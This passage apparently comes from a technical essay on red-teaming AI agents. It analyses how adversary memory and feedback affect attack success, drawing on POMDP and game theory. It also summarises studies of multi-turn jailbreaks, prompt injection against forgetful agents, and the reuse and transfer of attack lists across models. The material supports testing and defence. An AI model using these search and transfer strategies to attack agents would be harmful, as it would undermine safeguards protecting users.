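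Hiding the agent's internal state doesn't affect whether an adversary can have a positive chance of causing failure. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) reduces this question to finding a path in a graph. If some sequence of actions can lead to failure, an adversary that chooses uniformly at random on every turn has a positive chance of following it.

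Causing failure with probability exactly 1 is much harder, and the same paper proves that it can require memory exponential in the size of the model. The proof technique is easiest to see in the opposite problem, where the player must avoid a bad state. The run enters one of several loops whose lengths are different prime numbers, and the player cannot see which one. One action leads to the bad state everywhere except at the last position of a loop, and each loop also has an ordinary action that leads there from its last position. To stay safe, the player has to count until all the possible loops would be at their last positions at the same time. With loops of length 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, the model has 30 states, and the player needs 2,310 memory values. With fewer values, the player eventually reaches the bad state with probability 1.

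These results concern the worst model of a given size, and a particular agent may be easy to analyse. Software for analysing partially observable models is less mature than software for visible MDPs, and Andriushchenko and colleagues described it in 2023 as being in its infancy. One of the programs they list, PAYNT, searches for finite-memory strategies. This avoids the undecidable question if the tester sets the memory size, because a computer can in principle work out the best value achievable with, say, four memory states.

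### How much memory is enough?

In the original test, the adversary makes exactly three probes and then strikes. It needs very little memory to do this, assuming it sees the turn number and the latest reply without having to store them.

| Memory values | What to store before the third reply | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | 0.800 |
| 2 | whether the first two replies both pointed to 1 | 0.848 |
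| 3 | whether they both pointed to 1, both to 0, or disagreed | 0.896 |

A fourth value would add nothing, because only a disagreement makes the third reply matter.

Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026), in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, give a general lower bound on what a strategy loses if it can store only B bits. They look for a turn t on which the adversary may find itself in one of N situations, each calling for a different action, where any other action costs at least η in expected reward. Let E be the event that the adversary is in one of these situations. The loss is then at least

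γ^t · η · Pr(E) · (H − I − 1) / log₂ N,

or zero if this is negative. Here γ is the discount factor, H is the uncertainty in bits about which situation it is after the adversary has seen the current observation, and I is the number of bits of that uncertainty that the stored memory removes. The bound uses the best possible summary of the history with 2^B values, so I is at most B.

For example, an agent might show one of 1,024 equally likely passwords and ask for it on a later turn, when the screen is blank. The adversary scores 1 for the right password and 0 otherwise. Here H is 10, so an adversary with four bits of memory loses at least (10 − 4 − 1)/10 = 0.5, ignoring the discount. The true loss is larger, because four bits can distinguish only 16 passwords and the adversary is therefore right with probability at most 16/1,024.

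If the current observation determines the best action, H is zero and the adversary needs no memory for that decision, even if most of the agent's internal state is hidden. For example, an assistant's hidden reasoning may run to thousands of words, but if the adversary can always tell from the latest reply which message will work next, it loses nothing by being memoryless. A tester should therefore ask how the hidden state changes the adversary's best move rather than how much of the state is hidden.

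The bound can also be zero when memory is valuable. With a single hidden bit, N is 2 and H is at most 1, so the formula never gives a positive number, even though an adversary that forgets the earlier replies does 0.096 worse in the three-probe test. The theorem applies to discounted rewards. It also allows the rules to change from turn to turn, so B counts only what the adversary stores besides the turn number.

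Kutay and colleagues also calculate the loss exactly for one case. A hidden position moves at random around a circle of K points, and the player scores a point each turn for naming it. On each turn, a sensor reports the position with probability q and otherwise only the latest move. With B bits of memory, where 2^B divides K, a player using the best strategy names the right position on a fraction q + (1 − q) · 2^B / K of the turns after the first. For 16 points, two bits and q = 0.25, that is about 44%, compared with 100% for four bits. With two bits, the player stores the remainder when the position is divided by four, which can be updated after every reported move.

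### When a short window of recent turns is enough

A window of the last few observations is often a poor use of memory when old evidence is as good as new. Kutay and colleagues prove this for a hidden bit much like the one in the probing example, except that the environment occasionally redraws it and the player can see how long ago it last did so. With three bits of memory and at most seven turns between redraws, a running count of the 1s is optimal, and a window that uses the same three bits is strictly worse. For example, the replies 0000001 and 1110001 end in the same four digits, so the window cannot distinguish them, but the first contains one 1 and the second contains four, so the best guesses are opposite.

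Their experiments on 11 standard problems compare windows with RECAP, a method that stores the number of the closest match on a short list of representative beliefs. How well a window worked depended on the problem. In one, a window limited to three bits earned nothing, while RECAP earned 32.9 with the same memory, as much as a planner that tracked the full belief. In another, a two-bit window earned 0.46, almost as much as the full-belief planner's 0.47.

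Windows work well when the signal often reveals the hidden state exactly. Suppose this happens with probability at least q on every turn, whatever has happened before. The adversary can then ignore everything before the latest such signal. With a window of w turns, it can follow the best full-memory strategy until w turns pass without one, so in a test of N turns the failure probability it achieves falls short of V_hist by at most N · (1 − q)^w. For 20 turns, q = 0.5 and a window of 10, the shortfall is at most 0.02. The same bound holds if the agent visibly resets its memory with probability q, for example by starting a new conversation without saved notes.

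Random changes in the hidden state don't guarantee that a window of recent observations is enough. In the circle example, the starting position alone becomes useless for predicting the position many turns later. But a player who saw the position once and has added up the reported moves since then still knows the current position exactly, while a player whose window contains only moves has to guess.

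A more general condition is *filter stability*. Suppose two observers start with different beliefs and then see the same actions and signals. If their beliefs grow closer by a constant factor per turn on average, whatever the adversary does, older history soon stops mattering, and the loss from remembering only a window of recent turns shrinks exponentially with the window's length. Kutay and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Ali Kara and Serdar Yüksel on near-optimal finite-memory strategies, which uses such conditions.

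A window is also long enough if the evidence inside it nearly settles the question. In the probing example, an adversary that remembers the last 11 replies and follows the majority succeeds with probability 0.988. Perfect memory and unlimited probes could add at most 0.012.

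## What does memory gain against an agent the adversary does not know?

The theorem for visible MDPs and the examples with hidden reasoning both assume that the adversary knows every transition probability. A real attacker usually starts out knowing less. It may not know which model a company uses, what instructions the model has, or which messages the model tends to obey. Each reply then provides information about the agent itself, which an adversary loses if it forgets the replies.

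### Ignorance as a fact that never changes

One way to model an unknown agent is to list the agents the adversary might be facing. Each agent has its own transition probabilities over the same states, and the adversary faces one of them for the whole run without knowing which. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin and Sankur, 2018) introduces this model under that name. One of its examples is a medical treatment that has to work for two groups of patients whom doctors cannot tell apart.

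One way to score an adversary in such a model is by its success probability against the agent it does worst against, as in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025). The other is to give each agent a prior probability and average the adversary's success probabilities, which produces a POMDP in which the hidden part of the state never changes. The earlier probing example has this form if the hidden bit records which of two assistants the company bought.

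Randomising can help an adversary scored on its worst case over the possible agents, even if it doesn't help one scored on the average. Suppose one possible agent fails after message A, another fails after message B, and the wrong message ends the run. An adversary that always sends A has a guaranteed success probability of 0, while one that picks the message by a fair coin toss succeeds with probability 0.5 against either agent. If the two agents are equally likely and only the average counts, every choice scores 0.5. So an adversary with perfect memory may need to randomise to get the best guarantee, although it never needs to in a POMDP, where the score is an average.

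Chatterjee and colleagues describe two card games that show how an adversary learns when it does not know the agent. In the first, a 52-card deck is missing one card. The player can look at the top card and reshuffle as often as it likes, and then has one guess at the missing card. A player that remembers every card it has seen can wait until 51 different cards have turned up, which takes about 230 looks on average, and then name the missing card with certainty. A player that remembers only the latest card can rule out only that card, so it cannot guarantee a success probability above 1/51.

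In the second game, the deck has an extra copy of one card, and the player has to name that card. The player's best strategy is to guess the card it has seen most often. As in the probing example with unlimited probes, its chance of being right approaches 1 but never reaches it.

An adversary is in the first situation when a single reply can rule out an agent, and in the second when replies only change how likely each agent is. When the adversary can succeed with certainty, Chatterjee and colleagues show that n · k · 2^k memory values are enough for a model with n states and k possible agents. The factor 2^k comes from recording which agents the replies have not yet ruled out.

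When the adversary can approach certain success but not reach it, the memory it needs depends on how similar the agents are. For two possible agents, Raskin and Sankur show that memory with on the order of (1/η²) · log(1/ε) values is enough to succeed with probability 1 − ε against both, where η is the smallest nonzero difference between the agents' transition probabilities. Reducing that difference from ten percentage points to one raises 1/η² from 100 to 10,000.

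Sometimes no finite memory is enough for the adversary to do as well as possible. In one of their examples, chance decides when the adversary must stop sampling and choose its final action. The best rule is to choose according to which agent is more likely given the whole history. This requires keeping an exact tally, which can grow without limit. With enough finite memory, the adversary can still get arbitrarily close to the best achievable probabilities.

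Not knowing the agent also makes the best strategy harder to compute, though not as hard as in a general POMDP. Deciding whether the adversary can get arbitrarily close to certain success against every agent on the list is PSPACE-complete, but takes polynomial time if the number of agents is fixed. The same question is undecidable for POMDPs. For target success probabilities between 0 and 1, Raskin and Sankur prove the problem is NP-hard with just two agents, and it remains hard even if the adversary is restricted to memoryless strategies.

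Zhu and Lin reach a similar conclusion from game theory. They guarantee that K steps of memory are enough against a known agent with K steps of memory. The guarantee no longer holds if the agent is drawn at random from several such types at the start, because old evidence about the type stays relevant. If the type were redrawn every turn, old evidence would be useless and the last K steps would be enough. They also prove that computing a best response to the mixture is as hard as solving any discounted MDP with a fixed hidden context. They suspect this is undecidable but have not proved it.

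### One working message out of fifteen

Suppose exactly one of 15 messages makes an agent fail. The adversary doesn't know which one and has 15 attempts. Each attempt starts a fresh session, so the agent remembers nothing of earlier attempts. It refuses the other 14 messages in identical words.

An adversary that knew the agent would send the right message immediately and need no memory. An adversary that doesn't know the agent can use memory to try each of the 15 messages once, so it is certain to succeed. Without memory, the best it can do is choose uniformly at random every time, which succeeds within 15 attempts with probability 1 − (14/15)^15, or about 0.64. A deterministic memoryless adversary sends the same message all 15 times, so it succeeds only if that message is the right one.

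| Attempts | Never repeating a message | Choosing uniformly at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 5 | 0.333 | 0.292 |
| 10 | 0.667 | 0.498 |
| 15 | 1.000 | 0.645 |

The gain depends on the agent staying the same. If the working message changed at random before every attempt, both adversaries would succeed with probability 0.64. (Zhu and Lin state that a fixed draw and a fresh draw on each turn give equal payoffs when the opponents are memoryless and the game has a single state. Their proof covers only players that ignore the history, and this example shows that the claim fails for players that use it.)

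Here the adversary only needs to remember how many attempts it has made, because it can work through a list in a fixed order. It does not need to remember the replies or its own messages. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) studies this kind of problem for a fixed library of attacks, where the aim is to maximise the chance that at least one of the first K attempts works. One of its policies sorts the library by past success rate and uses no feedback.

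Avoiding repeats matters much less when there are many messages to choose from. Fifteen random choices from n messages form 105 pairs, so the probability that any two are the same is at most 105/n. When there are no repeats, the random adversary does as well as one that avoids them. The gain from avoiding repeats is therefore at most 105/n, however many of the messages work. With a million messages, that is about 0.0001.

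So when the message space is vast, any large gain over such an adversary must come from information in the replies. Suppose there are a million numbered messages, only one of which works, and each refusal reveals whether the working message has a higher or lower number. An adversary that halves the remaining range with each attempt can reach any of 2^15 − 1 = 32,767 messages within 15 attempts, which gives it a 3.3% chance of success. Without that information, its chance is 0.0015%, whether or not it repeats messages.

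This calculation assumes that the memoryless adversary spreads its choices evenly. A language model that receives the same request 15 times may write nearly the same message each time. Showing the model its earlier attempts could then help even if the replies to them contained no information.

### An experiment with agents that forget

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tested language models in almost exactly this setting. Each of its 21 scenarios has a task for the agent, a piece of text that the adversary controls, and an automatic check for failure. In one scenario, a coding assistant must not reveal a password left over from another user's session. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both adversary and agent. Each of the nine pairings was run five times on every scenario, for a total of 945 runs.

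A run lasted up to 15 rounds and stopped at the adversary's first success. The agent started every round in a fresh session, with no access to earlier rounds. The adversary kept its earlier inputs, the agent's replies and the scorer's feedback. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each agent had failed by a given round.

| Rounds allowed | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All agents |
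|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 13.0 | 9.0 |
| 15 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 16.8 | 11.4 |

A tester who gave each adversary a single attempt would have reported almost no failures. The rates were still rising when the runs stopped after 15 rounds, so these adversaries could have found more failures with more rounds.

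The table does not show how much of the increase comes from memory, because the adversary has also made more attempts by the later rounds. If every attempt independently had the first-round success rate of 3 in 945, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 4.7% of the time. The actual figure, 11.4%, is more than twice that. But three successes are too few to estimate the first-round rate precisely. It could plausibly be as high as 0.9%, which would raise the expected figure for 15 independent attempts to about 13%.

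To separate the two effects, Jain and colleagues ran a second experiment in which two versions of the adversary each had up to 15 attempts per run. One version kept its history, and the other could see neither its earlier attempts nor the replies. Across three scenarios, the version with history succeeded in 13 of 36 runs and the version without it in 0 of 36. If history made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 10,000 experiments.

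The direction of the effect is therefore fairly certain, but its size is not. Zero successes in 36 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. Opus produced 11 of the 13 successes. GPT-5.4, the other adversary in this experiment, succeeded in only 2 of 18 runs with history, too few to distinguish from none. Two of the successes are debatable, because the agent was reviewing code and approved a version that the adversary had repaired.

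The three scenarios were also easier than average for these adversaries. In the main experiment, the same model pairings succeeded in 19 of 60 runs (32%) on these scenarios, compared with 11% of all 945 runs. The gain from history is probably smaller in percentage points across all 21 scenarios, since many of them produced few or no successes with history available.

The experiment also does not show what the adversaries used their history for. The version without history lacked both the agent's replies and its own earlier messages, so it may have failed partly because it repeated itself. A third version that saw its own messages but not the replies would settle this.

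The choice of adversary mattered as well. Memory is only useful if the adversary can think of something better to try. In the main experiment, Opus succeeded in 16.8% of its runs as adversary, Gemini in 12.1% and GPT-5.4 in 5.4%, although all three had the same memory and number of rounds. Together they found 25 distinct successful inputs against Opus, 30 against GPT-5.4 and 53 against Gemini. The best single adversary found 15, 16 and 24 respectively, using a third as many runs.

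The counts also depend on the scoring rule. A broader check, which looks for forbidden text anywhere in the agent's output, raises the number of successful runs in the main experiment from 108 to 152. In some of the added runs, the agent repeated text that the adversary had supplied, so the higher count is not necessarily more accurate.

### Finding an attack and using it

If an agent starts afresh each session, earlier sessions don't change how it responds to a given message. The adversary's history can therefore only improve its choice of message. Once the adversary has found a message that works, it should be able to reuse that message without remembering how it found it.

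Jain and colleagues tested this with 62 successful runs from the main experiment. They replayed each run's inputs, unchanged and in order, three times against each of the three agents, with a fresh session for each input. The adversary in these trials was a fixed list, which needs a step counter but no feedback. The lists succeeded in 125 of 186 trials (67.2%) against the agent from the original run and in 44 of 372 (11.8%) against the other two agents.

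These percentages describe attacks that had already worked once, so they are not comparable with the success rates in the table above. Some of those attacks probably succeeded by luck and are less likely to succeed again. Testers should therefore measure a successful attack's success rate only in new runs.

The low rate against other agents suggests that most of what the adversaries had learned was about one particular agent. The exception was lists found against GPT-5.4, which worked against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, slightly more often than against GPT-5.4 itself. Lists found against Gemini worked against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114 trials. Excluding the trials of GPT-5.4 lists against Gemini, the transfer rate is 18 in 336, or about 5%.

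Memory may therefore be needed only for the first attacker's search. That attacker can then pass the result to others who know nothing about the agent and keep no history. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) separates searching from reuse in this way. During a discovery phase, the adversary uses the records and outcomes of earlier attempts to choose the next one. The evaluation then freezes what the adversary has found and allows one attempt on each new case.

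### Giving the agent a memory

An agent that remembers earlier attempts can become suspicious or easier to manipulate, like the office assistant that grew more trusting. Jain and colleagues compared agents that remembered the earlier rounds with agents that did not. Opus was always the adversary, with instructions written either for an agent that started afresh each round or for one that remembered the conversation. They ran each combination 54 times, across three scenarios and three agents.

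| Adversary's instructions assume | Agent starts afresh | Agent remembers |
|---|---|---|
| a fresh agent | 31 of 54 | 17 of 54 |
| an agent that remembers | 2 of 54 | 8 of 54 |

With the first set of instructions, giving the agent a memory cut the success rate from 57.4% to 31.5%. A difference of this size would arise by chance about once in 90 experiments. But 12 of the 14 lost successes came from one scenario, in which the agent turns a meeting transcript into a list of tasks. Successes fell from 13 of 18 to 1 of 18 in that scenario, and only from 18 of 36 to 16 of 36 in the other two combined.

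These numbers are not worst-case failure probabilities, because at least one of the adversaries was well below the best possible. Against the agents that remembered, the adversary succeeded 17 times with false instructions and only 8 times with true ones. An ideal adversary would never do worse for having correct information, because it could act as it would have without it. The instructions also mattered more than the agent's memory did, since changing them reduced the successes against fresh agents from 31 to 2.

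### Separating memory from the search budget

In most tests of chat models, the attacker and the model can both see the conversation so far. Methods that hold longer conversations usually also get more attempts, so it is hard to tell why one method beats another. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) addressed this by running five published multi-turn methods on the same 159 harmful requests under common conditions.

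One experiment compared a budget of up to 50 exchanges with the agent to a tighter one of at most 10, with no restarts. Under the tighter budget, one method's success rate fell by 20 to 36 percentage points, depending on the agent, while another's never changed by more than about 5. In some cases, the rule for judging success mattered even more. One method's success rate against Llama 3 8B fell from 93.1% by its own standard to 25.2% when three automated judges had to agree.

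Two of the five methods write each message after reading the conversation so far. The other three plan their messages before the conversation begins. With the tight budget and all three judges in agreement, the success rates in percent were:

| Agent | Two methods that write as they go | Three methods that plan ahead |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.3, 59.8 | 44.7, 19.5, 17.6 |
| GPT-5 | 25.2, 18.3 | 11.3, 10.7, 7.6 |
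| Llama 3 70B | 63.5, 59.1 | 40.3, 28.9, 17.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.9, 39.0 | 34.6, 22.6, 18.9 |

Against all four agents, both methods that write as they go did better than all three that plan ahead. To find out which components mattered, Zhang and colleagues swapped one component at a time in one of the two leading methods. Changing the component that writes the messages made the largest difference. Changing how the method revises a failed message, or how it decides whether to retry, had more moderate effects.

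This fits the idea that replies contain valuable information, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment with equal attempts. There are only five message-writing components, and they differ in many ways besides how they use replies. The methods that plan ahead also react somewhat to the agent, because they can revise a message after a refusal. Zhang and colleagues say only that better use of replies may explain the higher rates.

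In another of their comparisons, one adversary used a different prepared strategy for each run, while the other kept a single strategy and relied on random variation in its wording. The second succeeded more often in the first few runs, and the two eventually reached similar success rates. Avoiding repeated strategies therefore gave no clear advantage, which is consistent with the calculation for a large message space, although the two adversaries also differed in how they wrote their messages.

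*Reject, Remember, Retry* (2026) isolates the adversary's memory of failures more directly. Two of its adversaries have the same query budget, and both remove a failed exchange from the agent's conversation, so the agent forgets it. One adversary forgets it too, while the other receives an explanation of why the attempt failed before trying again. Since the agent forgets the failures in both cases, a difference between the adversaries' success rates would show what an adversary gains from remembering them.

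### One turn or several?

Single-turn and multi-turn tests often differ in the number of attempts as well as in what the agent and the adversary remember. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports success rates of 35% for single-turn attempts and 86% for five-turn conversations, and attributes the difference to the adversary's ability to adapt. But five independent attempts, each with a 35% chance of success, would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.65^5, or 88%. In practice they would do somewhat worse, because repeated attempts at harder requests tend to fail together. Even so, we cannot tell from the two percentages alone whether memory contributed anything.

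*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) reduces this problem by giving single-turn and multi-turn methods roughly the same number of calls to the agent. A multi-turn method gets one conversation of up to five turns, while one of the single-turn methods gets up to five separate calls and keeps a record of them that the agent never sees. The adversary has a history in both cases, so the comparison depends less on its memory than on whether the agent remembers earlier messages.

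An adversary can carry out a multi-turn attack without remembering the agent's replies. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,389 attacks of two to six turns, with every message written in advance. An adversary following one of these scripts needs to know only which turn it is on. Song and colleagues report that, for some categories of harmful request that look safe in single-turn tests, the scripts succeed much more often. This difference could come from the agent's memory of the conversation or from better-written messages, but not from an adversary reacting to the replies.

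*David vs. Goliath* (Nellessen and Kachman, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train two adversaries against an agent with access to tools. One could send a single message, with a larger allowance of text, and the other could hold a conversation of up to three turns. On very difficult tasks, the single-turn adversary's success rate peaked at 73.1% during training, and the multi-turn adversary's peaked at 77.4%.

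A gap of 4.3 percentage points between the highest points of two training runs could easily be noise. If the result holds up, it fits the distinction between finding an attack and using it. Training is itself a search with memory, because the adversary's weights store what it has learned from earlier attempts. A trained adversary therefore starts each new attempt with a good deal of information about the agent, and has less to gain from what it could learn in two more turns.

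## Does the answer change when the agent is trained against the adversary?

In the earlier sections, the agent's decision rule stayed fixed while the adversary looked for a way to make it fail. But when a developer trains the agent to withstand attacks, that rule changes in response to the adversary.

F(π, σ) is the failure probability when the agent uses decision rule π and the adversary uses strategy σ. A tester with a frozen agent has a fixed π and wants the maximum of F over σ. A developer wants to choose π to make that maximum as small as possible, which is the problem min_π max_σ F(π, σ). The theorem on memoryless strategies covers only the tester's maximisation. It applies again once the developer freezes the finished agent, but it does not establish which adversaries the developer should train against.

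### False reports to a fixed agent

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies a *state-adversarial MDP*, in which the adversary tampers with what the agent observes. On each turn, the adversary sees the true state s and gives the agent a report s̃ from a set B(s) of permitted reports, such as positions close to the real one. The agent chooses its action based on the report, but the action takes effect in the true state. For example, a false GPS reading can make a driver turn at the wrong corner, but it doesn't itself move the car.

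Work on this model usually scores the agent by its total reward, discounted by a factor γ per turn, and the adversary tries to make that total as low as possible. Suppose the agent is fixed and memoryless, so that it takes action a with probability π(a | s̃) after report s̃. Let V(s) be the lowest expected total that any adversary can force from state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation

V(s) = min_{s̃ in B(s)} Σ_a π(a | s̃) · Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a) + γ V(s′)],

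where R(s, a) is the agent's reward for action a in state s.

The adversary's actions are its reports. Averaging over the agent's choices gives an ordinary MDP, as it did for the office assistant, so some memoryless adversary is optimal. In each state, it can give any report that attains the minimum. Unlike the reachability equations, this equation has no false solutions. Putting two candidate solutions into the right-hand side multiplies the largest difference between them by at most γ < 1, so only one candidate can satisfy the equation.

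In a small grid world, an agent earns a point for reaching a target and loses one each time it enters a trap. Its decision rule is exactly optimal when its reported position is correct, and it contains no neural network that could process its input incorrectly. An adversary that shifts the reported position by one square still repeatedly drives the agent into a trap.

For larger problems, Zhang and colleagues train the adversary by reinforcement learning and treat the agent as a black box. One of their agents, a simulated four-legged robot without memory, scored 5,687 points on average when not attacked. The strongest earlier attack cut this to 268. The learned adversary cut it to −872 by making the robot walk backwards, so a tester who relied on the earlier attack would have overestimated the worst-case score by more than 1,000 points.

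### What the agent gains from memory

If we instead fix a memoryless adversary, its reports are random signals about the true state, so the agent now faces a POMDP and can gain from memory.

Zhang and colleagues gave the grid-world adversary's probabilities to a POMDP solver, which produced an agent with eight memory states. Against that adversary, the new agent earned nearly as much as it would have with true reports. A different adversary might do better against this agent, and would benefit from tracking which of the eight memory states the agent is in, because the adversary's decision problem is now defined on the product model.

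They also trained agents and adversaries together, updating each in turn. The table shows the average reward of memoryless and recurrent (LSTM) agents under the most damaging of six kinds of attack.

| Simulated robot | Ordinary training, no memory | Ordinary training, LSTM | Trained against an adversary, no memory | Trained against an adversary, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 784 | 976 | 1,224 |
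| Walker2d | 1,086 | 1,259 | 2,213 | 3,219 |
| Ant | −872 | −513 | 33 | 716 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 | −886 | 2,170 | 2,485 |

Training against an adversary helped all four robots, with or without memory. Memory without this training helped much less, and HalfCheetah did worse with memory than without it. Among the agents trained against an adversary, those with memory scored higher on all four robots, although the HalfCheetah difference is small compared with the variation between runs. The best results came from adding a penalty that discourages the agent from reacting sharply to small changes in its input, which gave the agents with memory scores between 1,772 and 4,806.

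I suspect these scores are too favourable to the recurrent agents. The learned attack, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, takes only the current true state of the environment as input, so it lacks the LSTM's memory, which is also part of the state the adversary faces. An adversary that tracked this memory might have pushed the scores lower.

### When both sides remember

Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, let the agent and the adversary both use everything they have seen. One of their examples is small enough to work through by hand. Without the choices that never help, it goes like this:

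- The agent goes left or right. Left leads to state 2 or state 3, and right leads to state 1 or state 2, with equal probability.
- The adversary sees the state and reports one. It can report state 1 as 1 or 2, state 2 as 2 or 3, and state 3 as 3 or 1.
- The agent bets or passes. A bet earns 2 points in state 2 and loses 2 points elsewhere. Passing costs 1 point in state 2 and nothing elsewhere.

An adversary that remembers which way the agent went can make its reports worthless. After a left turn it always reports 3, and after a right turn it always reports 2. The agent learns nothing from the reports, so it can do no better than bet every time, which earns 0 on average. Betting every time also guarantees an average of 0 against any other adversary, so the value of the game is 0.

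A memoryless adversary has to treat state 2 the same way whether the agent went left or right. If it always reports state 2 as 3, the agent can go right, where a report of 3 can only mean state 2. If it always reports state 2 truthfully, the agent can go left, where a report of 2 can only mean state 2. Either way, the agent averages 1 point. The adversary's best option is to report state 2 truthfully half the time, which holds the agent's average to 0.25 points.

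A developer who trains only against memoryless adversaries can therefore end up with the wrong agent. Suppose an agent chooses its turn by a coin toss, then bets only if the report is 2 after going left, or only if the report is 3 after going right. It averages exactly 0.25 against every memoryless adversary, the most any agent can guarantee against them. But an adversary that remembers the turn can make it pass every time it is in state 2, which lowers its average to −0.5. An agent that always bets looks worse in training, with an average of 0, but no adversary can lower that average.

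As in the earlier examples, the adversary would no longer need memory if the state recorded the missing fact, which in this case is the direction the agent went.

### No single best agent for every start

In a fully observable MDP, some memoryless policy is optimal from every starting state. Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that when an adversary falsifies the agent's observations, there may be no single policy that is optimal from every starting state, even if the agent has unlimited memory.

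In their example, action 1 earns a point in states 2 and 3, action 2 earns a point in state 1, and the other action in each state earns nothing. With γ = 0.99, earning a point every turn totals 100. An agent that always takes action 1 scores 100 from states 2 and 3 but 0 from state 1. An agent that picks its action by coin toss every turn scores 50 from any state. An agent that was best from every starting state would need to score 100 from state 3 and at least 50 from state 1.

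Suppose such an agent starts in state 1 and the adversary reports truthfully. To score at all, the agent must at some point risk action 2 after seeing only reports of state 1. The adversary may also report state 3 as state 1. If it does so when the agent starts in state 3, the agent sees the same reports and takes the same risk, so it scores less than 100.

A best agent exists for any given probability distribution over starting states, but which agent is best can depend on the distribution. The developer therefore has to decide which starting states matter most, whereas a tester with a frozen memoryless agent can use one adversary for all of them.

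### Computing an approximate equilibrium

Kaplowitz and colleagues look for an approximate *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain more than a small amount ε by changing its own strategy. They split each turn in two, so that the adversary chooses its report while the agent makes a dummy move, and then the agent acts while the adversary makes a dummy move. The result is a game in which one player sees everything and the other sees only signals, and an existing method can solve games of this kind. The method keeps an upper and a lower bound on the game's value and explores possible histories until the bounds are at most ε apart.

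Finding an exact solution for randomly generated games with four actions took 52 seconds on average when the games had eight turns. With ten turns, it took about 37 minutes on one core of a laptop and involved 3.1 million states and 8.6 gigabytes of memory. Every two extra turns multiplied the time by roughly 20 to 40, so exact solutions are impractical for long interactions.

The largest realistic test was the Atari game Freeway, with 12 decisions. On the standard settings the agent could play perfectly without looking at the screen, so false reports were harmless. Kaplowitz and colleagues therefore started the game at random from one of two positions that the adversary could make look alike. The agent's expected score was 0.857 with no adversary, 0.817 when both sides had memory, and about 0.759 when neither did. Giving both sides memory therefore helped the agent in Freeway, where it could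 detect manipulation, but helped the adversary in the left-or-right game.

### Moving at the same time

In a state-adversarial MDP, the agent acts after it receives the adversary's report. If both sides choose simultaneously instead, an adversary may have to randomise even when everyone sees the state. Kiefer and colleagues illustrate this with the hide-or-run game. A player hiding behind a bush wants to get home, and an opponent has one snowball. On each turn the player hides or runs, while the opponent waits or throws.

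| | Opponent waits | Opponent throws |
|---|---|---|
| Player hides | the turn repeats | player gets home, since the snowball is gone |
| Player runs | player gets home | player loses |

In red-teaming, the player might correspond to an adversary waiting to attack, and the snowball to a thorough security check that the agent can run only once.

Suppose the player runs with probability ε on every turn and the opponent throws with probability x. The player's chance P of getting home satisfies

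P = ε(1 − x) + (1 − ε)x + (1 − ε)(1 − x)P,

which gives

P = 1 − εx / (ε + x(1 − ε)).

This is lowest when x = 1, where it equals 1 − ε. The opponent cannot do better by varying x, because a fixed memoryless player always has an optimal memoryless response. A player who runs 1% of the time therefore gets home with probability at least 0.99, and this lower bound approaches 1 as ε shrinks.

No strategy guarantees exactly 1. If the player always hides, the opponent can wait forever. If the player ever runs with positive probability, the opponent can throw on the first such turn and has some chance of a hit. A deterministic player can guarantee nothing, because an opponent who knows the plan will throw on the turn the player runs.

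The player doesn't need to randomise if the opponent's strategy is fixed. If the opponent is known to throw with a fixed probability x > 0, a player who always hides gets home with probability 1. If the opponent never throws, the player can run. In both cases a deterministic memoryless strategy is optimal, which follows from the theorem for MDPs.

Kiefer and colleagues prove that in finite games of this kind, the player trying to reach a target always has near-optimal memoryless strategies. From any state where that player has an optimal strategy, a memoryless one is also optimal. If the players take turns instead, an optimal strategy always exists and can be deterministic. So the agent's adaptation alone doesn't make memory necessary for the adversary, as long as both sides see the full state and the adversary's only goal is to reach a target.

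Memory can still matter for exact optimality if the opponent has infinitely many actions. Suppose the opponent first picks a number q between 1/2 and 1. The hide-or-run game then starts with probability q, and otherwise the player loses immediately. A player who remembers q can guarantee a 1/2 chance of winning by running with probability q − 1/2 on each turn. A memoryless player who runs with a fixed probability ε falls short when q is close to 1/2, but by no more than ε/2.

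### When the adversary chooses the environment

Distributionally robust reinforcement learning trains an agent to do well in the worst environment from a given set, because the real world may differ from the simulator. The adversary chooses the environment's transition probabilities. In *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2025) determine when it matters whether this adversary is memoryless, has a step counter or uses the whole history.

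The answer depends partly on how freely the adversary can choose. In a stock-control problem, for example, the agent orders goods and the adversary sets the probabilities of customer demand. With full freedom, the adversary can set them separately for each possible order, so that demand is low after a large order and high after a small one. A more realistic adversary picks a *package* that fixes the effects of all the agent's actions in the current state, before it sees which action the agent takes. The answer also depends on whether the adversary can average the probabilities of different packages, and whether the agent can randomise.

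| The adversary chooses | The agent | Memoryless and history-dependent adversaries give the same value |
|---|---|---|
| separately for each state and action | may or may not randomise | always |
| a package for each state, blends allowed | may randomise | always |
| a package for each state, no blends | may randomise | guaranteed only if the agent is memoryless |
| a package for each state, with or without blends | is deterministic | guaranteed only if the agent is memoryless |

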